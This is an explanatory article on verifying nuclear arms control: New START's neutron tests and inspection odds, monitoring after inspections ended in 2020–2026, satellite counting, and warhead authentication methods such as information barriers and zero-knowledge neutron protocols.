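### Showing that an object is not nuclear

If an inspector saw five covered objects on a missile declared to carry four warheads, one might have been a decoy. The escorts could resolve the question by measuring neutrons from that object. Under START I, a low reading would not have proved the declaration correct, but it could be enough under New START, which did not count non-nuclear objects on a nuclear-armed missile as warheads.

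The host decided whether to use the detector, and its own escorts took the readings while the inspectors watched. The inspectors chose the point to measure and told the escorts where to put the detector, between 7 centimetres and 2 metres from the object. Either side could supply the detector, but the host needed the commission's agreement to use its own. The side that had not supplied the detector could examine it beforehand, much as the Soviets had examined the INF detectors.

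Before using an American-supplied detector in Russia, for example, the inspectors took two background readings, which could differ by no more than 30% of their average. Readings of 80 and 120 would fail, because the difference of 40 is 40% of their average of 100. The inspectors could then take a third reading and compare it with the closer of the first two. If that comparison also failed, they could not use the detector.

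They then placed a small neutron source against the detector and took two more readings, which also had to agree within 30%. They used these readings to calculate the detector's sensitivity, which had to be within 15% of the value a laboratory had marked on the detector. This check would have exposed a detector that had become too insensitive to register a warhead.

At the base, the escorts measured the background again at least 50 metres from the missile. They then moved the object the same distance away, or shielded the detector from the neutrons of the warheads still on the missile. They took two readings of the object and averaged them. The object passed as non-nuclear if the average was no greater than

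B + 4√B, rounded up

Here B is the average background count. If B is 100, the limit is 140.

The margin allows for random variation in neutron counts. Since the background figure and the object figure are each an average of two counts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √B. The limit is therefore four standard deviations above the background, so an object that emitted no neutrons would fail about once in 30,000 tests.

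A plutonium warhead would fail by a wide margin. At one metre, the plutonium models of Fetter and colleagues would give more than 600 times the natural background, so a detector with a background count of 100 would register over 60,000. Their faintest uranium model would exceed the limit of 140 only within about 35 centimetres of its centre, so inspectors would have had to place the detector almost against the object to detect it.

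When an object failed, the inspectors recorded the result, but the object did not automatically count as a warhead. The host had to satisfy the inspectors some other way or leave the question open.

### What ten inspections a year could find

Each side could open at most ten of the other's missiles a year, out of several hundred. If a share f of the missiles carries more reentry vehicles than declared, and inspectors choose n missiles at random, the chance that they open at least one overloaded missile is about

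1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

(1 − f) is the chance that one inspection finds a correctly declared missile. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n inspections do. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one finds an incorrectly declared missile.

Consider a force of 400 land-based missiles, each declared to carry one warhead but able to carry three. Each overloaded missile then adds two hidden warheads:

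| Share overloaded | Missiles overloaded | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in 10 inspections | In 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 40 | 80 | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 80 | 160 | 89% | 99% |

Inspectors would probably discover the 160 extra warheads in the last row, about a tenth of the treaty's limit, within a year. They would more likely than not miss 40 extra warheads in the first year. For a 95% chance of discovery at ten inspections a year, they would need 29 inspections (about three years) if one missile in ten were overloaded and 59 (about six years) if one in twenty were.

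The formula is an approximation because inspectors who have opened one missile would normally choose a different one next time. If N is the number of missiles and K the number overloaded, the exact chance is

1 − [(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next missile is correctly declared, given that all the earlier ones were. If 40 of 400 missiles are overloaded, the exact chance that ten inspections find at least one is 65.6%, compared with the approximate 65.1%. The difference is larger in a small force. If four of 40 missiles are overloaded, the exact chance is 70%.

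A state hiding extra warheads would be less likely to be caught if it concentrated them on a few missiles. If each missile had room for four extra warheads instead of two, the state could hide 80 warheads on 20 missiles rather than 40, and the chance of discovery in ten inspections would fall from 65% to 40%. Empty places on missiles therefore made cheating harder to detect, and they also made breakout faster.

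Inspectors could open missiles on at most ten inspections, and each visit to an air base reduced that number by one. If two of the ten inspections went to air bases, the chance of finding a 10% violation fell to 57%.

These figures all assume that every missile is equally likely to be chosen. That was never quite true, because inspectors picked a base first and could reach only the missiles there. Suppose 100 of the 400 missiles are away on patrol, and the owner has put 30 of its 40 overloaded missiles among them. Then only ten of the 300 missiles within reach are overloaded, and the chance of discovery in ten inspections falls from 65% to 29%. If all 40 are away at every inspection, the chance is zero. The freeze stopped an owner from sending missiles away after learning which base the inspectors had chosen, but not from planning its patrols beforehand.

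Concentrating the violation at one base would not necessarily help the owner. If 40 of the 50 missiles at one of eight equal bases are overloaded, an inspector who chooses a base at random and then a missile at random still has a one in ten chance of finding one. If inspectors visit every base, they have at least an 80% chance, because they will check at least one missile at the base where four in five are overloaded. The owner gains only if it can predict that inspectors will not visit that base.

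Intelligence could further improve the odds of detection. If satellite images or intercepted messages led inspectors to suspect particular missiles and doubled their chance of choosing an overloaded one, a 10% violation would be as easy to find as a 20% one. But a single discovery would not show how many other missiles were overloaded, and the owner could describe it as a mistake. The inspecting side would need more inspections, or other evidence, to tell a mistake from a deliberate programme.

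By the U.S. State Department's count, the two countries held 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020. The combined quota for nine years was 324, so both sides used almost everything they were allowed. Each had made about 90 Type One inspections. If all of these had been at missile bases and the missiles had been chosen at random, each side would have had a 99% chance of finding a violation that affected 5% of the other's force throughout the period, and a 60% chance if it affected 1%.

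### Telemetry, the missile plant and fewer inspections

Critics in the United States objected that New START gave up some of the evidence START I had provided. New START replaced START I's full sharing of telemetry with exchanges "on a parity basis", in amounts the two sides agreed on. Kristensen put the amount at five test flights a year.

The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that verifying New START no longer required telemetry, because the treaty counted reentry vehicles directly and did not restrict new types of missile. This argument is convincing for the count of deployed warheads but weaker for breakout, because flight data can help analysts judge how many more warheads a missile could carry, and an inspection of its current load cannot.

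The other major loss was the permanent inspection post at the Votkinsk missile plant. The Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it in New START. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, which gave the United States time to direct a satellite at it. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this notice, the identifiers and the inspections at bases would together expose any militarily significant breach.

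These measures worked best for missiles that Russia declared. Russia would not have given notice when a secret missile left, so a satellite would have had to be watching at the right moment to detect it. An inspector at the gate needed neither the notice nor the satellite. Russia would still have needed somewhere to keep the missile, crews to maintain it and a launcher to fire it from, all outside the declared bases. A few hidden missiles might have gone undetected, but a large force would have been much harder to conceal.

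Critics also noted that the annual number of short-notice inspections fell from 28 to 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that a Type One inspection both checked a base's declared data and counted reentry vehicles, which had required separate visits under START I. Counting each Type One inspection twice brings the total back to 28. The number of sites to inspect had also fallen, from around 70 to 35.

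That calculation is fair for the general data about bases. For the warhead count, the relevant number is how many front sections inspectors could see, which was ten a year under both treaties. New START improved each viewing by letting inspectors check a declared load, not just an upper limit.

### Converted submarine tubes and bombers

A state could reduce its number of launchers and bombers by converting them instead of destroying them. New START's rules for this were far less demanding than START I's, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rules let each side choose cheaper methods, but left more room to argue over whether a conversion was real.

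The United States had 14 missile submarines with 24 tubes each. It converted four tubes on every submarine, 56 in all, so they could no longer launch a Trident II. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. At the February 2018 deadline for meeting the limits, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer perform their nuclear role. Counting all 97 would have raised the American total to 897.

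The inspection annex gave Russia ways to check US conversions. The converting country exhibited the first example of each type and showed its distinguishing features. On later visits, up to five inspectors could look into a converted tube on a missile submarine and confirm that it had the same features and still could not launch a missile. For a converted bomber, they could read the tail number and compare the aircraft with the one exhibited.

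These checks depended on the exhibition, much as the START I cover measurements had depended on a demonstration. If Russia was not persuaded that the first converted tube was unusable, finding the same changes in 55 others would not resolve its doubts. Russia objected that the changes could be reversed. Inspectors could see that a part was missing, but not how quickly a shipyard could put it back. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements.

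If the United States had restored all 56 tubes and filled them with Trident IIs carrying eight warheads each, it would have added 448 warheads to its official total. Restoring the 41 bombers would have added only 41, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, even though together they could have carried 820 weapons at 20 each. The two governments had not resolved the dispute when the inspections stopped.

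## Estimating warhead loads without inspections, 2020 to 2026

American inspectors last opened a Russian missile under New START in March 2020, according to *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), a paper by a critic of the treaty. The treaty stayed in force for almost six more years, during which the United States also lost its other treaty evidence about Russian warheads. The yearly US assessments from that period give some idea of what the inspections and other evidence had contributed.

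### From the pause to expiry

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept exchanging data twice a year and notifying each other when a missile or launcher changed status. So for almost three years, Washington knew what Russia said it had deployed but could not open a missile to check.

Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022, and later that year it rejected American efforts to restart the visits. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. One of his reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), was a Western effort to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, withheld its own data that March and stopped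 most of its notifications on 1 June. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without any verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Each side now has to judge the other's compliance from its own intelligence.

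### What the State Department could certify

While the treaty was in force, the State Department had to report to the Senate each January on how it was working. The United States has found Russia noncompliant since 2022, at first because Russia refused inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. Determining whether Russia had too many warheads was a separate and harder problem.

In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads all year, and it thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" at times. It called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to national security.

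The reports' findings on compliance changed little from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that successive reports after the suspension found no large-scale activity above the limits, though the report on 2024 stood out for suggesting a small excess. By early 2026, three reports in a row had been unable to confirm compliance with the warhead limit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* says the January 2026 report concluded that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps, a finding that leaves room for a small excess.

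The department said it had doubts about 2024 because Russia had been close to the limit when it last supplied data and had since withheld the evidence that would have shown whether it was over. Russia's twice-yearly declarations had given the total number of warheads, the numbers on land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base. Its notifications had shown when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long-term maintenance, which took their warheads out of the count.

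Each inspection revealed the load of only one missile, so most of the count came from these declarations. Inspections gave the Americans a reason to believe them, since Russia ran some risk of exposure if it filed false figures. The department conceded that restoring everything would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that American agencies used national technical means to reach even their judgment about a small excess. The agencies presumably started from Russia's last declaration and tracked which missiles and submarines entered or left service. If so, their estimate will become less accurate as that declaration ages. The public will also hear less about the estimate, because the law required the annual report to be published only while the treaty was in force, according to NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight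 Tools Shouldn't*.

### What satellites still show

Launchers remain fairly easy to count. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, describes how satellites can observe each type. Silos are visible during construction because digging them moves so much earth, some 1,100 cubic metres for one American Minuteman silo about 24 metres deep. In 2021, private analysts using commercial images found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Analysts can identify a mobile launcher by its size and the number and spacing of its axles. They can also count submarines in port and bombers on an airfield, and watch the few plants that build them. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud.

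It is harder to tell whether a launcher holds a missile. In one commercial image of a submarine with open hatches, the shapes in the tubes could be missile canisters or seals to keep out water. American spy satellites capture about three times as much detail, with a resolution of 10 centimetres or better. Outsiders learned this in 2019, when Donald Trump posted a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site.

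The load stays hidden, but the work of changing it is more visible because it requires heavy vehicles and an open silo. Loading a whole SS-18 took about 12 hours, according to an American estimate from 2000. But a crew adding warheads may look much like a crew doing maintenance, so analysts would have to notice an unusual number of crew visits.

Morić and Korda argue that the State Department's confidence about 2024 shows that remote monitoring could detect significant violations. This is plausible for missiles and launchers, but the department's confidence is weaker evidence for warheads, because satellites are not known to have detected a large violation and the department could not confirm the warhead total in the same report.

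### How far the total could vary

Russia's declaration for 2018 shows how much depends on the load. It listed 527 deployed missiles and bombers with 1,444 warheads, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. Suppose that 60 of the 527 were bombers, each counted as one warhead. The other 467 were then missiles carrying 1,384 warheads, or just under three each. The treaty total is

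W = 467 × L + 60

where L is the average load of a missile. Satellites can check the 467 but not L.

For a high value of L, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. Taking the upper figure gives this range:

| | Average load per missile | Warheads on missiles | Total with bombers |
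|---|---|---|---|
| Loads as declared in 2018 | 2.96 | 1,384 | 1,444 |
| Loads that just reach the limit | 3.19 | 1,490 | 1,550 |
| Every spare place filled | 4.46 | 2,084 | 2,144 |

The declaration and the estimate of spare places are about eight years apart, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, the lowest and highest totals differ by 700 warheads, and once the crews had finished loading, satellite images would show the same 467 missiles in every case.

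The first two rows differ by only 106 warheads, so two extra warheads on each of 54 missiles would have broken the limit. The State Department could not rule out a violation of about this size. Ten random inspections in a year would have had a 71% chance of opening at least one of those 54 missiles. In the nearly six years without inspections, the United States could have opened almost 60 missiles, which would have raised the chance to 99.9% if every missile had been available for inspection.

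Schneider makes the much stronger claim that Russia could have secretly added warheads to much of its force since March 2020, and he considers it likely that it added at least some. He cites two published estimates of the most warheads Russia could deploy, 2,475 and about 2,800, and thinks the true maximum may be higher because Russia's new missiles may carry more than the Soviet ones they replace.

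The lack of inspections makes secret loading possible, but it is not evidence that it happened, and the State Department's confidence about 2024 counts against a large increase. Schneider also quotes a senator who said in 2010, before the inspections began, that the United States could not reliably verify the 1,550 limit. If the senator was right, losing the inspections made less difference than Schneider suggests.

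Russia faces the same uncertainty about American missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. Filling them all would add 800 to 900 warheads, though 400 to 500 is more realistic because commanders want some lightly loaded missiles. About half of the 400 land-based missiles could go from one warhead to three, which would add another 400.

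The speed of a buildup matters as well as its size. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but reloading the submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes that the United States had converted under New START. The funding supports Russia's old complaint that the conversions were reversible, although reversing them would probably take months or years.

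### Opening a missile for a satellite

Morić and Korda want to recover some of the lost count through "cooperative technical means". With national technical means, a state must only avoid interfering with the other side's satellites. Under this proposal, it would also expose agreed items when those satellites passed overhead. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data without sending inspectors. The arrangement could be informal, and China might join later.

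To check whether a silo held a missile, the inspecting side would choose the silo and a time window, and the host would open the door. To let the inspecting side count warheads, the host would also remove the shroud from the chosen missile and leave the reentry vehicles in view. If the vehicles needed protection from the weather, the host could keep a soft cover on them until the satellite arrived.

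A sharp enough image would show how many reentry vehicles were on the front section at that moment. Taken from a few hundred kilometres up, it could not reveal their exact dimensions or materials. Morić and Korda therefore think the host would not need to cover them, which would avoid the disputes over hard covers that troubled START I. But other countries' satellites could photograph the reentry vehicles too, so Morić and Korda suggest keeping the time secret and the window short.

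Unlike New START's neutron detector, the image could not distinguish warheads from decoys. It would establish only an upper limit on the number of warheads, so a missile with four visible objects would carry at most four.

Even that limit holds only if nobody removed a reentry vehicle before the satellite arrived. New START's inspectors were on site to watch for this, but satellites follow predictable orbits, and a crew needs time to uncover a missile's front section. Morić and Korda reply that the host would learn which missile to display too late to change its load. Unless other satellites could watch the silo throughout, negotiators would have to agree on an interval long enough to remove the shroud but too short to remove a warhead as well.

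Displays would disturb a base less than a visit, so the parties might accept more of them. If one missile in ten were overloaded, 30 random displays a year would have a 96% chance of including at least one overloaded missile, compared with 65% for ten displays. If crews removed the extra warheads in time on half of these occasions, the chance of discovery would fall to 79%, and if they always did so, extra displays would achieve nothing.

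An indirect check might detect some attempts to load extra warheads, because the warheads have to travel from storage to the missile. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the access roads of storage sites. A truck would shift the chains, and radar satellites could detect the new pattern on a later pass. They admit that a few warheads might still move undetected.

They also suggest a simpler alternative, counting a fixed number of warheads for every missile. This would need no displays, but the official total could be far from the real one, as it was under START I.

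Morić and Korda expect their system to be less likely than inspections to detect cheating at first, but they expect the gap to narrow as analysts learn each side's routines. Its main advantage is political, since it needs no inspectors and Russia refuses to admit them. It is unclear whether Russia would uncover its missiles for American cameras, given that Putin's 2025 offer included no verification.

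### After Shenzhen

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February 2026 to discuss a multilateral treaty, according to *Reuters* (2026), Fakti.bg's Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report. In October Trump said that the United States was negotiating reductions with both Russia and China, but he gave no details, according to *Трамп* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

On 19 November Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and did not provide for monitoring. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts before it joins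 arms control talks. The omission could be a sign of flexibility, but it is weak evidence because the remarks were short.

In December the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China in any format, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball urges the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of a freeze on missiles and bombers, but without inspections or displays they could not confirm that the missiles carried no extra warheads.

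## Warheads in storage: confirming an object without seeing its design

New START counted the warheads on deployed missiles and left out those in storage. The last Russian and American declarations listed a combined 2,893 deployed warheads (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). That total excluded spare warheads, retired warheads and all shorter-range weapons. Podvig (2023, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*) notes that no past arms control agreement covered the warheads themselves.

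A limit on all warheads would be harder to check because a stored warhead has no launcher to count. By the estimates Podvig uses, the United States had about 230 non-strategic (mostly shorter-range) weapons in 2023 and Russia had about 1,800. Most of their delivery systems can also carry conventional weapons, so the number of aircraft or missiles is a poor guide to the number of warheads. American bombs in Europe are stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, each of which can hold up to four bombs. One report suggested that six of the 11 shelters at Volkel, a Dutch air base, held nuclear weapons in 2019. An analyst who counted all 11 shelters on a satellite image and assumed one vault in each could conclude only that the base held between zero and 44 bombs.

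A closed container in the bunker may hold a real warhead, a dummy or nothing. Under a treaty that requires dismantling warheads, a state can cheat by handing over dummies and keeping the real ones. If the treaty instead limits the number of warheads or bans them from a site, the state can cheat by passing off a real warhead as something harmless. Inspectors therefore need ways to confirm that an object is a warhead, which is called authentication, and ways to confirm that it isn't one.

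### Attribute tests and template tests

An attribute test checks whether an object has properties that the parties expect of any warhead, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead the inspectors already trust. Yan and Glaser review about two decades of work on both kinds of test in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

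Attribute tests are easier to set up because inspectors can check the equipment on unclassified material and do not have to store any secret data. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a cheat can also learn from the threshold what will pass. Suppose a state has to dismantle ten warheads containing 4 kilograms of plutonium each, and the threshold is 2 kilograms. It could present ten objects with 2.1 kilograms each and keep 19 kilograms, enough for four more warheads of the same kind. Raising the threshold to 3.9 kilograms would remove most of the gain, but inspectors would then learn from every pass almost exactly how much plutonium the design uses.

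A template test is harder to fool because the object has to match a detailed radiation pattern. It can also tell one type of warhead from another. In a blind trial, an American system that probes objects with neutrons distinguished 16 types of weapons and components. A less detailed pattern can also work. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories that identifies items from the gamma rays counted in just 16 energy bands. Pantex, an American weapons plant, had used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers.

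The main weakness of a template is that the reference warhead might be a dummy, in which case every matching dummy would pass. The usual proposal is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspectors pick at random, since a state would be unlikely to put dummies on missiles it might have to fire. The recorded template is also secret, and somebody has to store it between inspections without letting the inspectors read it or the host alter it.

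### The information barrier and the problem of trust

Both kinds of test collect data that the host cannot let an inspector see. The Slava experiment showed how much outsiders could infer from 24 minutes of gamma-ray counting. An information barrier encloses the detector and its computer in a sealed system. The computer analyses the secret measurement and shows only the agreed answer, such as a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure.

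Both sides then need to trust the box. The host needs to check that it does not record or transmit anything beyond the light, which is called certification. The inspector needs to check that the green light reflects a real measurement, which is called equipment authentication. A hidden switch could make the box accept dummies, and a hidden transmitter could leak the warhead's design. Each side also has reason to distrust a box that the other has had alone. The host will probably insist on keeping the box after it has measured a warhead, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it before the next inspection.

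American laboratories built one system between 2005 and 2008 from commercial parts. They bought the parts without telling the seller the purpose, then picked among them at random, so that nobody could know which ones to tamper with. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips have components large enough to examine. A modern chip has millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray inspection to rule out an added circuit.

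Random selection can also protect the host from equipment the inspector supplies. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector brings n copies of an instrument, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining pair. They give the chance that tampering escapes notice as

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies, the formula gives about a 2% chance that two altered copies are exactly the two left over. If the inspector needs only one altered copy to steal a secret, the chance that it is left over is 2/n, or 20%, so the host would want many more than ten copies.

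### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to turn these ideas into a working system in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* reports that the two countries were prepared to place surplus weapons plutonium under international monitoring while it was still in classified shapes. The IAEA could not use its normal safeguards methods because they would have exposed those shapes.

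The parties settled on three attributes. A container had to hold plutonium, the plutonium's mass had to exceed 2 kilograms, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1. Weapon-grade plutonium, with about 6% plutonium-240, passes this last test. Russian scientists designed the equipment with American support. It combined a neutron counter, which measures mass, with a gamma-ray detector, which measures the mix of isotopes, behind an information barrier.

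A container that passed would then have gone, under seal and surveillance, to a plant that converted the plutonium to an unclassified form out of the inspectors' sight. Inspectors would have measured the plutonium again before and after the conversion, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

The initiative ended before the equipment was ready. Russian and American scientists finished it later and demonstrated it at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, in June 2009, using several kilograms of reference plutonium. They ran it both with the data visible and with only the pass or fail result visible. The initiative had not solved the problem of authenticating the instruments, but it did produce a model verification agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think governments could still use.

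The three attributes suited the initiative's purpose, which was to store plutonium securely, whatever its shape. Checking them would not have shown that a particular warhead no longer existed. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a stricter system that checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. Chinese weapons scientists completed a similar system in 2011.

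Britain and Norway studied whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, so no real warhead design was at risk (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The teams negotiated access during a visit in December 2008 and followed the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead at a mock-up plant in Norway in June 2009.

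The second visit included the first field test of two information barriers that Norwegian and British scientists had designed together. The mock weapon, called Odin, contained cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium, which let scientists from both countries work on the same equipment without handling secrets. The substitution also made the measurement easier, because these sources emit far simpler gamma-ray patterns than plutonium. The exercise was therefore a better test of joint design and negotiated access than of the barriers' ability to recognise a warhead.

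### Menzingen: checking that nothing is there

Podvig proposes avoiding secret measurements altogether by verifying that certain sites have no nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States would move their non-strategic weapons from bases near aircraft and missiles to a few central storage sites, and inspectors would check that no nuclear weapons remained at the bases. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) rehearsed such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland.

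Under the model rules, the host freezes movements at the chosen site, much as under New START. It then hands over a diagram that sorts the buildings into those that could store a nuclear weapon and auxiliary ones that could not. Inspectors walk the site to check the diagram and can ask to look closely at two auxiliary buildings. If the host refuses, they photograph the outside of the buildings and refer the dispute to a joint commission. Inside a storage building, they compare the room with a floor plan, look for hidden spaces and choose up to three objects for closer examination.

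At a NATO base, inspectors can rule out a container on size alone if it is smaller than a B-61, the American bomb deployed in Europe. The host can open larger containers to show that they are empty. Large containers that the host will not open are harder to check. New START's neutron test does not work on them because their walls could hide shielding, and the treaty did not allow the test on objects in containers. The Menzingen team instead took measurements using its own radiation sources, which can help expose shielding. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, by Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, describes the neutron and gamma-ray measurements.

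The organisers concluded that the approach was viable. However, the host was cooperating, and the inspectors skipped several checks that would matter if a host were trying to cheat. They did not authenticate the radiation equipment, and they confirmed the location by reading the coordinates from an escort's smartphone. In a real inspection, the host would also have several hours between learning that inspectors were coming and learning which site they had chosen, and could use that time to empty a base. Podvig answers that this would take several vehicles or aircraft, which satellites might see.

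A single forbidden item at the site proves a violation, as it does under a total ban on a type of missile. But the inspection doesn't show how many warheads are in the central stores, and a state that kept its vaults and guards could bring the weapons back.

### A flat result: the zero-knowledge protocol

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template test that never records the secret data, and published the full version in *Nature* in 2014. The test borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

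Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

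For a warhead, the marbles are neutrons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe a beam of fast neutrons that passes through a container to an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the warhead. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector beforehand, giving it a preload equal to the complement of the count it expects:

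preload + expected count = agreed total

Take an agreed total of 1,000 and three detectors. In this invented example, the dummy has a core of lighter metal that lets more neutrons through:

| Detector | Count through real warhead | Preload | Total for real warhead | Count through dummy | Total for dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the edge | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Behind the middle layer | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
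| Behind the core | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |

The real warhead gives a count of 1,000 everywhere. Both sides knew this in advance, so the inspector learns only that the warhead matches. The dummy gives 1,150 behind the core. A count of 1,000 varies randomly by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 is far too large to be chance.

The preload must also vary randomly, in the same way as a real neutron count. If the host could set the preload behind the core to exactly 700 every time, only the 300 neutrons from the beam would vary. Repeated totals would then scatter by about 17 instead of 32, and an inspector could calculate the secret count from the scatter.

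A cheating host could instead preload the core detector with 550, so that the dummy also reaches 1,000. The protocol guards against this by requiring the host to supply two sets of preloaded detectors before the inspector chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected item. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and the other for the dummy, the inspector has a one in two chance of swapping them. After a swap, the detector behind the core would read 850 for the reference warhead and 1,150 for the dummy. The host's chance of escaping detection falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

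The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which remains until someone counts it, so the detector needs no electronics that either side could alter. In a computer simulation, the scientists replaced the tungsten in a British test object with lead. When the test was set to reject 5% of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99% of the fakes.

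### What the physical tests found

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built a small version at Princeton, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under a cover, with seven bubble detectors behind it. They exposed each pattern ten times and added up the results, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. Then they scored how far the seven totals differed from that number. A genuine item should score about seven on average.

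| Item inspected | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | 453 | Below 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 133 and 88 | At most 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The test easily caught the larger changes but only narrowly caught the fake with the aluminium cube. That fake would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only scores that a genuine item would produce less than 1% of the time. More bubbles or repeated tests would make the method more sensitive. The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but did not show how small a change in a real warhead the method could detect.

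Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a host that presents several dummies. If there are n items including the reference, and a mismatched item slips through with probability β, the host escapes with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β at 10%, this is 19%. The term 1/n is the chance that the inspector happens to give the one real warhead the only preload that matches it. A second, independent round would bring the host's chance below 4%.

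Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia objected in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the protocol proves only that items are identical, and "they could also all be statistically equivalent to an empty container". It therefore needs an authentic reference warhead at every inspection, which somebody has to guard between visits, whereas an ordinary template system needs only the recorded measurement.

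They also showed that mistakes could leak secrets. If the container is slightly out of line with the detectors, the edges of the warhead's parts appear as pairs of high and low counts. If the beam fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. Cryptographers can tolerate errors by repeating a test thousands of times, but here each measurement might take hours, and a failure could expose something an honest host needs to hide. The protocol survives these objections, but its secrecy is guaranteed only when the equipment and both parties perform as planned.

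A group at MIT instead physically encrypted the radiation signal before it reached the detector. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, described an early version. The 2026 experiment by Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory combined this encryption with an information barrier simple enough to take apart.

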